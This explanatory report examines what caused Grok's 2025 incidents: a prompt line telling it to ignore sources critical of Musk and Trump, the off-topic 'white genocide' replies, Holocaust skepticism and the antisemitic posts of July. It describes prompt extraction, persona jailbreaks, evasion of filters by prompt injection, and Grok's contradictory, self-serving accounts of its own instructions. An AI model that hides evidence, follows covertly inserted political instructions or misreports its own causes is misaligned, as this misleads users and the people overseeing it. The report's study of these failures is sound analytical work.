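# What caused Grok's 2025 outputs: instructions, training, users or the model itself

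## What shapes a chatbot's answer and how a cause can be shown

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in March 2023. People use it through its own app and website, and on X, formerly Twitter, where it answers in public. Its output caused an outcry several times during 2025. In February it had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. In July it praised Hitler, and within days users noticed that a newer version searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. In November it flattered Musk to an absurd degree. Each time somebody named a cause: an employee's edit, old code, bad training data, the model's own reasoning, or users who had provoked it. These explanations came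 from xAI, from journalists and researchers, and in a few cases from Grok itself when users asked. Each episode raises the question of how anyone could establish what made the chatbot write what it did.

### From training to reply

The first stage that shapes any reply is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, as the political scientist Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). For Grok, xAI chooses the collection. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a technical summary of the version released that November, lists public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. For Grok 4.5, a model of July 2026, xAI's *Public summary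 of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* also mentions posts from X and puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is far too much for anyone to read, so xAI controls the sources and the filters but hardly any individual sentence. xAI follows pre-training with what it calls mid-training, a further round on selected material to improve particular knowledge and skills.

At this point the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Timoneda's example, such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on prompts paired with good responses. A few thousand pairs can be enough for it to handle subjects the pairs don't cover. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further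 training pushes the chatbot toward answers that would rank high. xAI uses examples and human feedback in this way, along with tasks whose answers a computer can check and grading by other models.

Behavior rewarded in post-training tends to spread. For example, raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. A model tendency is a pattern of behavior that comes from the trained model and appears across many prompts without anyone asking for it. Tendencies are hard to trace because the weights contain no single line that an engineer could point to or delete.

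The system prompt is much easier to inspect and change. It is text that the company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, and users normally don't see it. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) describes system prompts as high-priority instructions and uses them, among other things, to tell its models not to mislead the user. An edit needs no retraining and can affect every conversation that follows. The effect can also be large. Timoneda cites research on political questionnaires in which a persona written into the system prompt determined the answer, rather than the choice of model.

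Grok also uses retrieved text, meaning posts, web pages or search results that the system gives the model while it prepares an answer. xAI controls the search tools, but strangers write most of what they return. According to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The model's habit of searching for facts about itself led it to a word that came from the web. xAI responded by changing the system prompt. Where a company makes a fix is therefore weak evidence of where the problem began.

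The user's message also shapes the answer. In a private chat, one person writes the input, but on X it includes a public thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that about 80 percent of the requests were replies inside existing threads. A larger collection, *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), holds 182,707 threads with an average of six turns, many with several human participants. Grok's answer may therefore depend on posts by people who never addressed it.

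Filters are separate software that can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. xAI controls these too. Its Grok 4.1 card mentions filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and sexual abuse material, and its safety framework mentions filters for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Both documents date from the end of 2025, and neither mentions filters for hateful or political speech. By xAI's count, the filter for restricted biology missed 3 percent of the requests it should have caught, and 20 percent when the test added a prompt injection, text planted so that a model will treat it as an instruction.

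The last factor is chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. A screenshot of one terrible answer shows that the system could produce it, but not whether it would do so once in ten tries or once in a million.

With many chatbots, one company, the developer, trains the model and another, the operator, deploys it with instructions. For Grok on X, xAI did both. Musk controlled both xAI and X, and in March 2025 he combined them under one holding company. Outsiders supplied the users' messages and much of the retrieved text, but xAI controlled nearly everything else. The prompt and old code that xAI blamed were parts of its own operation, whereas blaming users placed the cause outside the company, which is a reason to ask for good evidence when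 it did so.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) connects the October announcement with Trump's call to speak of "Super Intelligence". xAI is still the least confusing name for the company because all the episodes of 2025 happened under it.

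### Reply bot, app and API

"Grok" may refer to any of three products listed in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026): the company's apps, x.com and the API.

The best-known form of Grok on X is the @grok account, a bot that replies in public when a user tags it. Bobek and colleagues date its arrival to March 7, 2025. It has its own system prompt and takes the thread as input. Conversations in the Grok app are private and use a different prompt; SpaceXAI publishes the prompts for the chat assistant and the bot separately on the code-sharing site GitHub. The API is an interface that lets programmers query the model directly, without the consumer product's system prompt, and write their own instructions. The bot, the app and the API may also run different models. When Grok 4.5 came out, xAI planned to bring it to the consumer apps and to X "at a later date", according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5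 Model Card*.

There is some direct evidence that these differences matter. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared the bot's verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts that users had asked it to check. The bot agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time, significantly less often than the humans agreed with one another (64.0 percent). Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the humans more often, at a rate not significantly different from the human level. The gap may be smaller, since *Fact-check?* (2026) gives figures for a set of 188 posts on which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. Still, finding no problem through the API in September does not show that the reply bot had none in July, because the bot had a different prompt, a different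 kind of input and perhaps a different underlying model.

### Attribution by comparison

Attribution here means identifying which part of an AI system, or which person, caused an output, based on evidence of what would have happened if that part had been different or that person had acted differently. To show that a line in the system prompt caused extreme replies, a tester keeps the model, the questions, the retrieved text and the settings fixed, runs the system many times with the line and many times without it, and compares how often extreme replies appear. Engineers call this test an ablation when it removes a component. If the rate is 5 percent with the line and zero without it, the extreme replies depended on the line under those conditions.

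Timoneda's study uses this logic. It put scripted users into 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, including Grok. The users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, so if a system answers liberals and conservatives differently, the identity explains the difference. The design does not show why the system responds to identity. The trained model might adapt to the user by itself, or a system prompt might instruct it to, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which. The study also compares two releases of Grok, but this is weaker evidence about the cause because training and instructions may both have changed between releases.

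Real incidents rarely offer a clean comparison. If xAI deletes a line from the prompt and the bad replies stop, that is some evidence that the line caused them. But the company may have added a filter or switched off the bot the same day, and users may have stopped asking the questions that led to those replies. Only xAI could rerun the exact system of that day with and without the line. An outsider who has the text of the prompt can try to approximate this test through the API, but no outsider can retrain the model on different data to see what changes.

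The number of test replies also matters, because the outputs in question can be rare. If 1,000 test replies contain no extreme one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual 95 percent standard. Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies would produce about 22,000 faulty replies, yet a test of ordinary size could easily miss it.

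A hypothetical test illustrates a further difficulty. Testers pair each of two models, A and B, with two system prompts, one neutral and one provocative. They collect 1,000 replies from each of the four combinations and count the extreme ones.

| Invented figures: extreme replies per 1,000 | Neutral prompt | Provocative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 50 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |

A company that runs model A with the provocative prompt wants to know what caused its 50 extreme replies. If it goes back to the neutral prompt, the count falls to 0, so the prompt accounts for 100 percent of them. If it keeps the provocative prompt and replaces model A with model B, the count falls to 1, so model A accounts for 98 percent. Both results are correct, but they add up to 198 percent because 49 of the replies need both the provocative prompt and model A, and each comparison counts those 49 in full.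 When causes act together like this, their shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide the extreme replies between the prompt and the model. It averages each component's effect over the different orders in which the components could be introduced, and here it assigns 25.5 replies to the prompt and 24.5 to the model. This division is an accounting convention and doesn't predict the effect of changing one component. A manager who read it as "the prompt is half the problem" would expect a neutral prompt to halve the number of extreme replies, but it would eliminate them.

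The table also shows how careful people can reach opposite conclusions. Someone who tests model A with the neutral prompt finds nothing wrong with the model. Someone who tries the provocative prompt on model B sees one extreme reply in a thousand, which could be luck, and decides that the prompt was harmless. Neither has tested the combination that caused the damage. xAI's safety tests have the same limit. The company sensibly tested Grok 4.1's refusals, honesty and sycophancy with the production system prompt, but the results apply only to that model with that prompt, and a later edit creates an untested combination.

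### Cause, intention and answerability

Disputes about Grok often fail to separate what caused an output from who intended it and who is responsible for it. Comparisons like those above can settle the cause. The evidence for intention lies in messages, testimony and records of who changed which file. A sentence in the system prompt has the same effect on the model whether its writer wanted the result, misjudged the wording or pasted it in by mistake, so no test of the model can show which of these happened.

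Who is answerable for an output depends on who had the authority and the means to prevent it, or to stop it once it began. If an employee changes the prompt without permission and fully intends the result, the edit is the cause, but the company is still answerable for a process that let one person rewrite the instructions of a public product. xAI has also taken on a kind of duty by stating in its safety framework that it monitors Grok's public replies on X and responds rapidly to risks. That is a reason to hold it answerable for replies that stay up for hours, whoever caused them.

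Misuse by a user also differs from an influence that starts inside the system. A user misuses a chatbot by trying to get an output it should refuse, for example with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around its training. An influence starts inside the system when training or instructions steer the replies given to people who sought nothing of the kind. xAI's framework makes a similar distinction between "abuse potential", which includes weakness to jailbreaks, and "concerning propensities", such as deceiving the user. It lists system prompts among the safeguards, but a system prompt can also introduce an unwanted influence.

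The best clue is usually who received the output. If a topic turns up in unrelated conversations, the users can hardly have manipulated the system into raising it. If extreme replies follow only loaded questions, misuse is a better explanation, though seldom a complete one. Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's safeguards without any technical attack, by asking it to take on a persona or by drawing it into their own tone. When such simple prompts are enough, the model's susceptibility to them is also a cause, as it was for model A in the invented example. On X, the provocation may also come from a third person. If someone tags @grok with an innocent question under a thread of other people's provocative posts, the words that influenced the reply may have come from neither the person asking nor xAI.

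## February and May 2025: two prompt changes blamed on employees

### February: an instruction about sources

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within days users were sharing screenshots in which it said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The company's first remedy was a line in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI instructed Grok not to comment on death penalty cases and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause. So xAI was already using the prompt to suppress a political answer whose origin it did not yet understand.

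Grok 3 also tended to name Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X. On February 23 a user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction on this question: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Walls's post, which Latin Times reproduces, shows the line in the part of the prompt that dealt with search results. The instruction told Grok to disregard retrieved text that supported one of the possible answers, rather than giving it an opinion of Musk to repeat.

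Users found the line by asking Grok for its instructions. eWeek describes one who told Grok to print out all the instructions it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" and got a list that included the line. Text obtained this way needs confirmation from another source, because a model can invent a prompt instead of repeating its real one. Babuschkin publicly confirmed this line.

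*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) collects several posts on X in which Babuschkin explained the change. He said an employee had pushed it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and, according to Babuschkin, had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point." He thought the system was working as it should, since the prompts were open and users had caught the problem.

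VentureBeat quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asking whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder instead reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. The two accounts could both be true if the reviewers approved a big update without reading every line, but they differ on whether the fault lay with an employee who bypassed the company's checks or with checks that took place and failed.

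The prompts were "open" only in a limited sense. xAI had not yet published them, and users could read them only because Grok would repeat them on request. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt itself told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to keep the text from appearing in ordinary answers.

The evidence about the wording is therefore very good, but the evidence about its effect is thinner. Walls got Grok to criticize both men even with the line in place. Nolan, whose article appeared on February 24, asked Grok the misinformation question and got the answer "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation", as one would expect once the line was gone. But when The Decoder tried again in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 said the biggest spreader of misinformation was hard to identify, even after the tester rephrased the question. xAI said it had not changed the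 prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that further training, or an adjustment to the probabilities of certain outputs, may have been the cause. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such controls.

By mid-May, Grok was again naming Musk as the likely top spreader in at least one answer, quoted in AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Some of these shifts may be due to chance and others to a changed model, since the evidence is only a handful of answers from each date, with no count of how often each kind appeared. The February line is a confirmed attempt to steer Grok's answers about Musk, but nobody outside xAI measured how well it worked.

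### May 14: South Africa in unrelated replies

On May 12, the first group of Afrikaners, members of South Africa's white minority, landed in the United States as refugees. Trump had suspended refugee admissions from other parts of the world but made an exception for them, saying they faced a "genocide" at home. The South African government strongly denied this. Musk, who was born in South Africa and was then an adviser to Trump, had been making similar claims on X.

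"White genocide" is a far-right conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white populations. Its South African version rests on attacks on farms and on "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song whose title uses a word for a white farmer. Some farm attacks do end in murder, but no evidence supports the claim of a genocide. Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that police data suggest the attacks affect all racial groups and are usually motivated by theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that tracks extremism, which found that white South Africans were underrepresented among the country's murder victims.

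Grok had been giving roughly this answer, including about Musk's own posts. On March 24, Musk complained that the "legacy media" never mentioned white genocide in South Africa. When a user asked Grok to check the post, it replied that no trustworthy source supported him. On May 13, Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, each supposedly standing for a murdered white farmer. Users tagged Grok again, and it identified the crosses as the Witkruis Monument, which honors victims of farm attacks of all races, and described the attacks as part of South Africa's wider crime problem. Musk's post had 43 million views by the next day, according to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'*.

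The next day, Wednesday, May 14, the @grok account began bringing up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. One user asked how many times the television service HBO had changed its name. Grok answered (twice since 2020), then started a new paragraph, with no transition, about whether "white genocide" was real. A baseball account asked for the season statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a shortstop for the Baltimore Orioles. Four minutes later, Grok replied with one sentence of statistics and several about farm murders. Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, noticed the pattern and posted examples.

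A Gizmodo writer tested Grok while the problem lasted. The writer searched X for the word "puppy", found a year-old post with a photo of a comedy writer's dog, and replied "@grok is this true?" Grok's answer was about farm murders in South Africa. Grok gave normal answers to the same question under a famous joke about a household budget and to a question about an article in Time magazine. Gizmodo guessed that the joke got a normal answer because users had asked Grok about it before.

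Nobody knows what share of replies went wrong. VentureBeat wrote of "nearly every thread". The technology site Ars Technica searched the account for "genocide" or "Boer" and found dozens if not hundreds of off-topic replies, according to a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. Many had already disappeared by then. Three attempts by one reporter are too few to estimate the rate, but they show that the fault did not affect every answer.

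The replies were also less one-sided than the headlines about them. Many set out the claim, added that courts and experts disagreed, and ended undecided. In the HBO reply Grok was "skeptical of both narratives", and in the reply about the puppy it warned that mainstream sources "can downplay real fears" and that exaggerated claims lacked proof. Such replies still misled readers by presenting a debunked claim as an open question, and they clearly differed from Grok's reply about the crosses the day before. But not every reply changed that day. The user who had asked about Musk's claim in March asked on Wednesday whether anything had changed, and Grok replied that no credible evidence supported the claim.

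These replies stopped within hours. At 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, Gizmodo noted that the reply about the puppy had disappeared along with many others. Accounts differ on who removed them. AFP reported that Grok deleted its own posts, while The Decoder wrote that X appeared to have done it. When a user asked about the deletions, Grok answered that the reason was unclear but that X's moderation policies "likely play a role", which was evidently a guess. The deletions spared later readers some misinformation, but they also removed the public record that outsiders could have used to work out when the replies began, how many there were and which questions prompted them.

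### What xAI disclosed

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement on X late on Thursday, May 15. It dated the cause to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when, in its words, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X." The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and this violated xAI's internal policies and core values. Whoever made it had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI said that it had conducted a thorough investigation.

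xAI promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, to add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to have a monitoring team work around the clock to respond to bad answers that the automated systems missed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the company had reversed the modification.

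In its statement, xAI specified when and where the change was made. The edit was to the reply bot's prompt, so the Grok app and the API did not necessarily share the bot's behavior. On most other points, xAI disclosed less than Babuschkin had in February.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the instruction | Users extracted it and Babuschkin confirmed it | xAI described it only as a specific response on a political topic |
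| Person | An unnamed employee, formerly at OpenAI | No one |
| Motive | The employee thought it would help | None given |
| How it got past review | The employee asked nobody, or reviewers missed it | Someone "circumvented" the process; no detail |
| Musk's role | "Not involved at any point" | No mention |

Strictly speaking, xAI did not blame an employee. It did not say who made the change, and it mentioned employees only when promising that they would not be able to do such a thing again. Gizmodo pointed this out at once in *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The Associated Press report in Newsday attributed the change to "an employee at xAI", which is a natural reading of the statement but goes beyond it. Grok jokingly told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". A few weeks later, The News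 Minute's *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* reported that the company had blamed a rogue employee.

### A prompt edit, poisoned data or retraining

Before xAI posted anything, several people had guessed that the cause was a change to the prompt. Paul Graham, a technology investor, wrote that the replies looked like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave the fullest argument in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*. He thought that xAI was adding text about South Africa before each user's message. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer, whereas this change was clearly "rolled out quickly and haphazardly".

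While the replies were still appearing, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true. Grok gave the genocide answer. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but these replies kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and had made a mistake that caused it to come up far too often.

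The main alternative explanation was retraining. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who also considered the system prompt a likely cause, told 404 Media that xAI might have fine-tuned Grok, or trained it further on a small set of new examples. If such training goes too far, the model overfits and applies the new pattern where it does not belong. Riedl also mentioned a third technique, amplifying the internal features that represent a concept in a model, and said nobody does that by accident. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic amplified the features for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge constantly, including in answers to unrelated questions.

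An outsider might also have poisoned the data by planting text in Grok's training data or in posts it would retrieve. Text planted in the training data would have had no effect until xAI trained a model on it and deployed that model. Text in retrieved posts could have worked at once, and there were many posts about South Africa that week. But an ordinary search for HBO's old names or a shortstop's statistics does not return articles on farm murders, and a planted post in one thread would not explain replies in hundreds of others.

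The sudden onset of the replies is only limited evidence that a prompt edit caused them, because switching to a new model also takes effect at once, even if the company spent weeks retraining it. The quick end is limited evidence too, since a company can restore an older model almost as fast as it can delete a sentence from a prompt. The speed rules out retraining only if someone decided on the change shortly before it appeared, for example in reaction to the refugees' arrival on Monday or Grok's reply about the crosses on Tuesday. The timing makes that plausible, but it is an assumption.

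In most of the examples, Grok first answered the question competently and then changed the subject, often with a phrase such as "Regarding" and a fixed set of items: the song, the farm attacks and the courts. This looks like a model answering the user while also following someone else's instruction. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Golden Gate Claude instead worked the bridge into the answer itself. When a person asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. An overfitted model might also do worse at the original question, but Grok mostly did not.

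Computer scientists writing in The News Minute report that independent researchers later produced similar replies by putting a short instruction in front of ordinary prompts. The instruction was to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite "Kill the Boer". This shows that such an instruction is enough to cause the behavior, but not that xAI's prompt contained those words. An outsider also proposed the same words as an edit to xAI's public repository after the incident.

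The evidence makes an inserted instruction by far the best explanation, and xAI, which could read its own files, said that this was the cause. It is less clear where the instruction was inserted. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* mentions a suggestion that it reached Grok through a peripheral tool rather than the prompt itself. A tool that attached the same notes on South Africa to every request would produce much the same replies. It might even explain why Grok told one user that it was to accept the claims as real "based on the provided facts", a remark quoted in NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025). The two routes are almost impossible to tell apart from the outside, but the difference affects the remedy, because publishing the prompt would not expose text that comes in through a tool.

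### What Grok wrote about its own instructions

Users and reporters also asked Grok this question. During the episode, it wrote to one user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic. On Thursday it wrote to Nolan and Smith that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative as real and to treat the song as racially motivated, against its "core design". Grok gave its most detailed answer to Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, in text it presented as the exact wording of the instruction. AI Futures Project reprints it. According to that text, Grok was to accept white genocide as real, acknowledge the complexity of the issue, ask for more primary data and stay skeptical of "mainstream narratives" that dismissed the claims, all "even if the query is unrelated".

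If this text is authentic, Grok's off-topic replies resulted from its instructions rather than from the malfunction Golbeck supposed. The text would also explain their odd tone, which mixed insinuation with balance.

The match between the May text and Grok's replies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Grok could read posts on X. By the time people were asking it for explanations, X was full of its strange replies and theories about them. In one conversation that Futurism describes, Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. It could have used such material to make up a prompt that matched the replies perfectly. The same method had worked for the February line, however, which users extracted and Babuschkin confirmed. xAI has neither confirmed nor denied that the May text is genuine.

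Grok's other explanations contradict this one. It told Straight Arrow News that the cause was a "misalignment in my training data" (*Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa*). In an answer that a reader posted under an article in The Present Age, it called the claim that xAI had instructed it "not accurate" and blamed an over-weighted subset of its training data. That answer linked to two news reports on the affair. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed the unauthorized change instead. Its explanations depended at least partly on what it had most recently read, so they add little to xAI's statement. The problem of relying on a chatbot's account of itself came up again in the summer.

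### Who ordered the change

None of this evidence shows who wrote the instruction, since the replies would look the same whoever wrote it. But people suspected Musk from the first hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a rival of Musk's, posted a parody in which he began to explain the matter and then changed the subject to white genocide, as Grok had.

The case against Musk is circumstantial, and Gizmodo sets it out most fully. He had long promoted the claim, and Grok had publicly contradicted him about it the day before. The hour of the change doesn't clear him, because 3:15 a.m. in California was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where an account that tracks his plane showed him about to land. There was also a precedent from 2023, when, according to Platformer, Musk flew to San Francisco and had Twitter's engineers change the algorithm because he was annoyed that President Biden's post about the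 Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own. Musk's silence about Grok added to the suspicion. DiResta observed in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that he was posting about South African politics and his character in a video game, but not about Grok.

The February change strengthens the suspicion. Twice in three months, someone changed Grok's instructions without approval, and both changes favored Musk, first his reputation and then his opinions. It would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated, but a common cause need not be an order from Musk. Staff might have acted on their own, based on what they knew or thought he wanted. Gizmodo concedes this possibility and says it has no proof of his involvement. Babuschkin gave a similar explanation for the February change, saying that an employee thought it would help.

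xAI's denial deserves an equally close reading. The company said that the change was unauthorized, that it broke internal policy and that its author had evaded review. If that is true, nobody with the power to approve the edit had approved it through the proper channel. This fits an employee acting alone much better than it fits the owner. Grok made the point in its own way when a writer for Rolling Stone asked whether the rogue employee was Musk: the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern." Grok had no knowledge of the matter, but as an argument the remark has some force. The result also counts somewhat against a deliberate plan by Musk, since it made his cause look ridiculous and led xAI to open its prompts to the public. VentureBeat considered a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment just as possible.

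Still, xAI's denial in May was narrower than the one in February, when Babuschkin said outright that Musk was not involved. In May, xAI denied only that the change was authorized. If an owner told an engineer to skip the review, the company could still truthfully say that the change circumvented its process. xAI presumably consulted its edit logs and internal messages for its investigation, but it published none of them, so neither the accusation nor the innocent explanation has been proven.

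xAI's responsibility does not depend on the answer. After February it knew that one person could put a politically loaded line into Grok's instructions, and Babuschkin had taken comfort in the fact that users noticed. In May someone did it again, and again users found the problem before the company said anything about it.

### The Holocaust replies

On May 15, the day after the South African replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed. Grok answered that historical records "often cited by mainstream sources" put the number at around 6 million, but that it was skeptical of these figures "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same reply, which CTech gives in full, it condemned the genocide and called its scale undeniable. The 6 million figure is well established. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum derives it from Nazi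 documents and from prewar and postwar population data. As The Independent noted, the State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimization of the number of victims.

The next day, another user asked Grok why it had been skeptical. Grok's reply blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14", which had made it question mainstream narratives, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial*. Another post cited a "programming error, not intentional denial" and said that Grok now followed the historical consensus, but it still referred to an academic debate on exact figures. A third answer, quoted in Futurism, defended the original reply as "nuanced, not skeptical".

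The first explanation rests on similar wording. The instruction text that Grok gave Tufekci requires primary data and skepticism toward mainstream narratives, and the Holocaust reply uses the same vocabulary. The Decoder considered an unintended side effect possible for this reason. But the text is unconfirmed, and the South African replies had largely stopped by Thursday, when Grok gave the Holocaust answer. If xAI had removed the whole instruction by then, the instruction could not have caused the reply. It could have caused it if xAI had removed only part of the instruction, or if the change reached some conversations later than others.

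The authorized prompt is another possible explanation. The instructions xAI published on GitHub on Thursday included "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A model that follows these too literally might well express doubt about a number it associates with mainstream sources, even without a rogue edit. xAI could have tested which explanation was right by rerunning the question with and without each instruction, but it published no such test.

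Some reports say that xAI confirmed Grok's explanation. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article in an AI newsletter, states that xAI attributed the Holocaust reply to the earlier change, and NZCity reports that xAI blamed a "programming error, not intentional denial". The newsletter quotes no statement from xAI, and The Independent had traced the words NZCity quotes to Grok's own post. The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the reply was related to the change of May 14. By May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, but the link to the unauthorized change still depended on Grok's own claim.

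## July 2025: the antisemitic posts and xAI's explanation

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI explained this in more detail than it had Grok's behavior in May, when it blamed an edit but never published the wording. This time it published the instructions it held responsible, gave the hour they took effect, and reported that it had tested which of them caused the posts. Parts of this explanation can be checked against the public record.

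### From Musk's complaints to the apology

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was true, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that on June 21 Musk asked X users for politically incorrect but factually true statements to use in training. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. In his post, he did not say whether the model, the prompt or both had changed.

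A change to Grok's prompt is part of the explanation. On Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added several lines to the prompt it publishes on GitHub. The Verge reported the new wording the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". The Verge added that xAI might also have made changes it did not publish.

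xAI dates the fault itself to Monday, July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, when an update to the bot's software went live. The worst posts appeared on Tuesday, July 8. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 that afternoon, Pacific time. NPR observed that Grok stopped giving text answers first and went on producing images for a while. On the same day xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt. About an hour after the shutdown, xAI stated through the Grok account that it was removing the inappropriate posts and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on ...".

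On Wednesday, July 9, Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Grok had also insulted politicians in Turkey and Poland, so a Turkish court ordered a ban on it that day, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission. xAI released Grok 4 the same day, as planned before the scandal. The company published an apology and technical explanation in a thread dated July 12.

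### Unprompted and solicited posts

The post that first drew wide attention was a reply to a neutral question. On Tuesday morning, someone posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a young woman reacted to a crude remark about women in the military. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg" and said she was celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then remarked on her surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. Neither the question nor the screenshot was about the floods or Jews.

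Grok had also identified the wrong person. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok tagged seems to have been unconnected to the woman in it. The name probably came from a troll. Czopek, citing Rolling Stone, reports that an account calling itself Cindy Steinberg had described the children who died at a Christian summer camp as "future fascists". Grok apparently attributed this remark to the woman in the video.

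Several users then asked what Grok meant about the surname, and it answered with stereotypes about Jews and left-wing activism. Their question was a natural response to such a remark and hardly an attempt at manipulation. CBS News also reports that Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified the woman but kept making antisemitic comments about "Steinberg", sometimes later in the same conversation.

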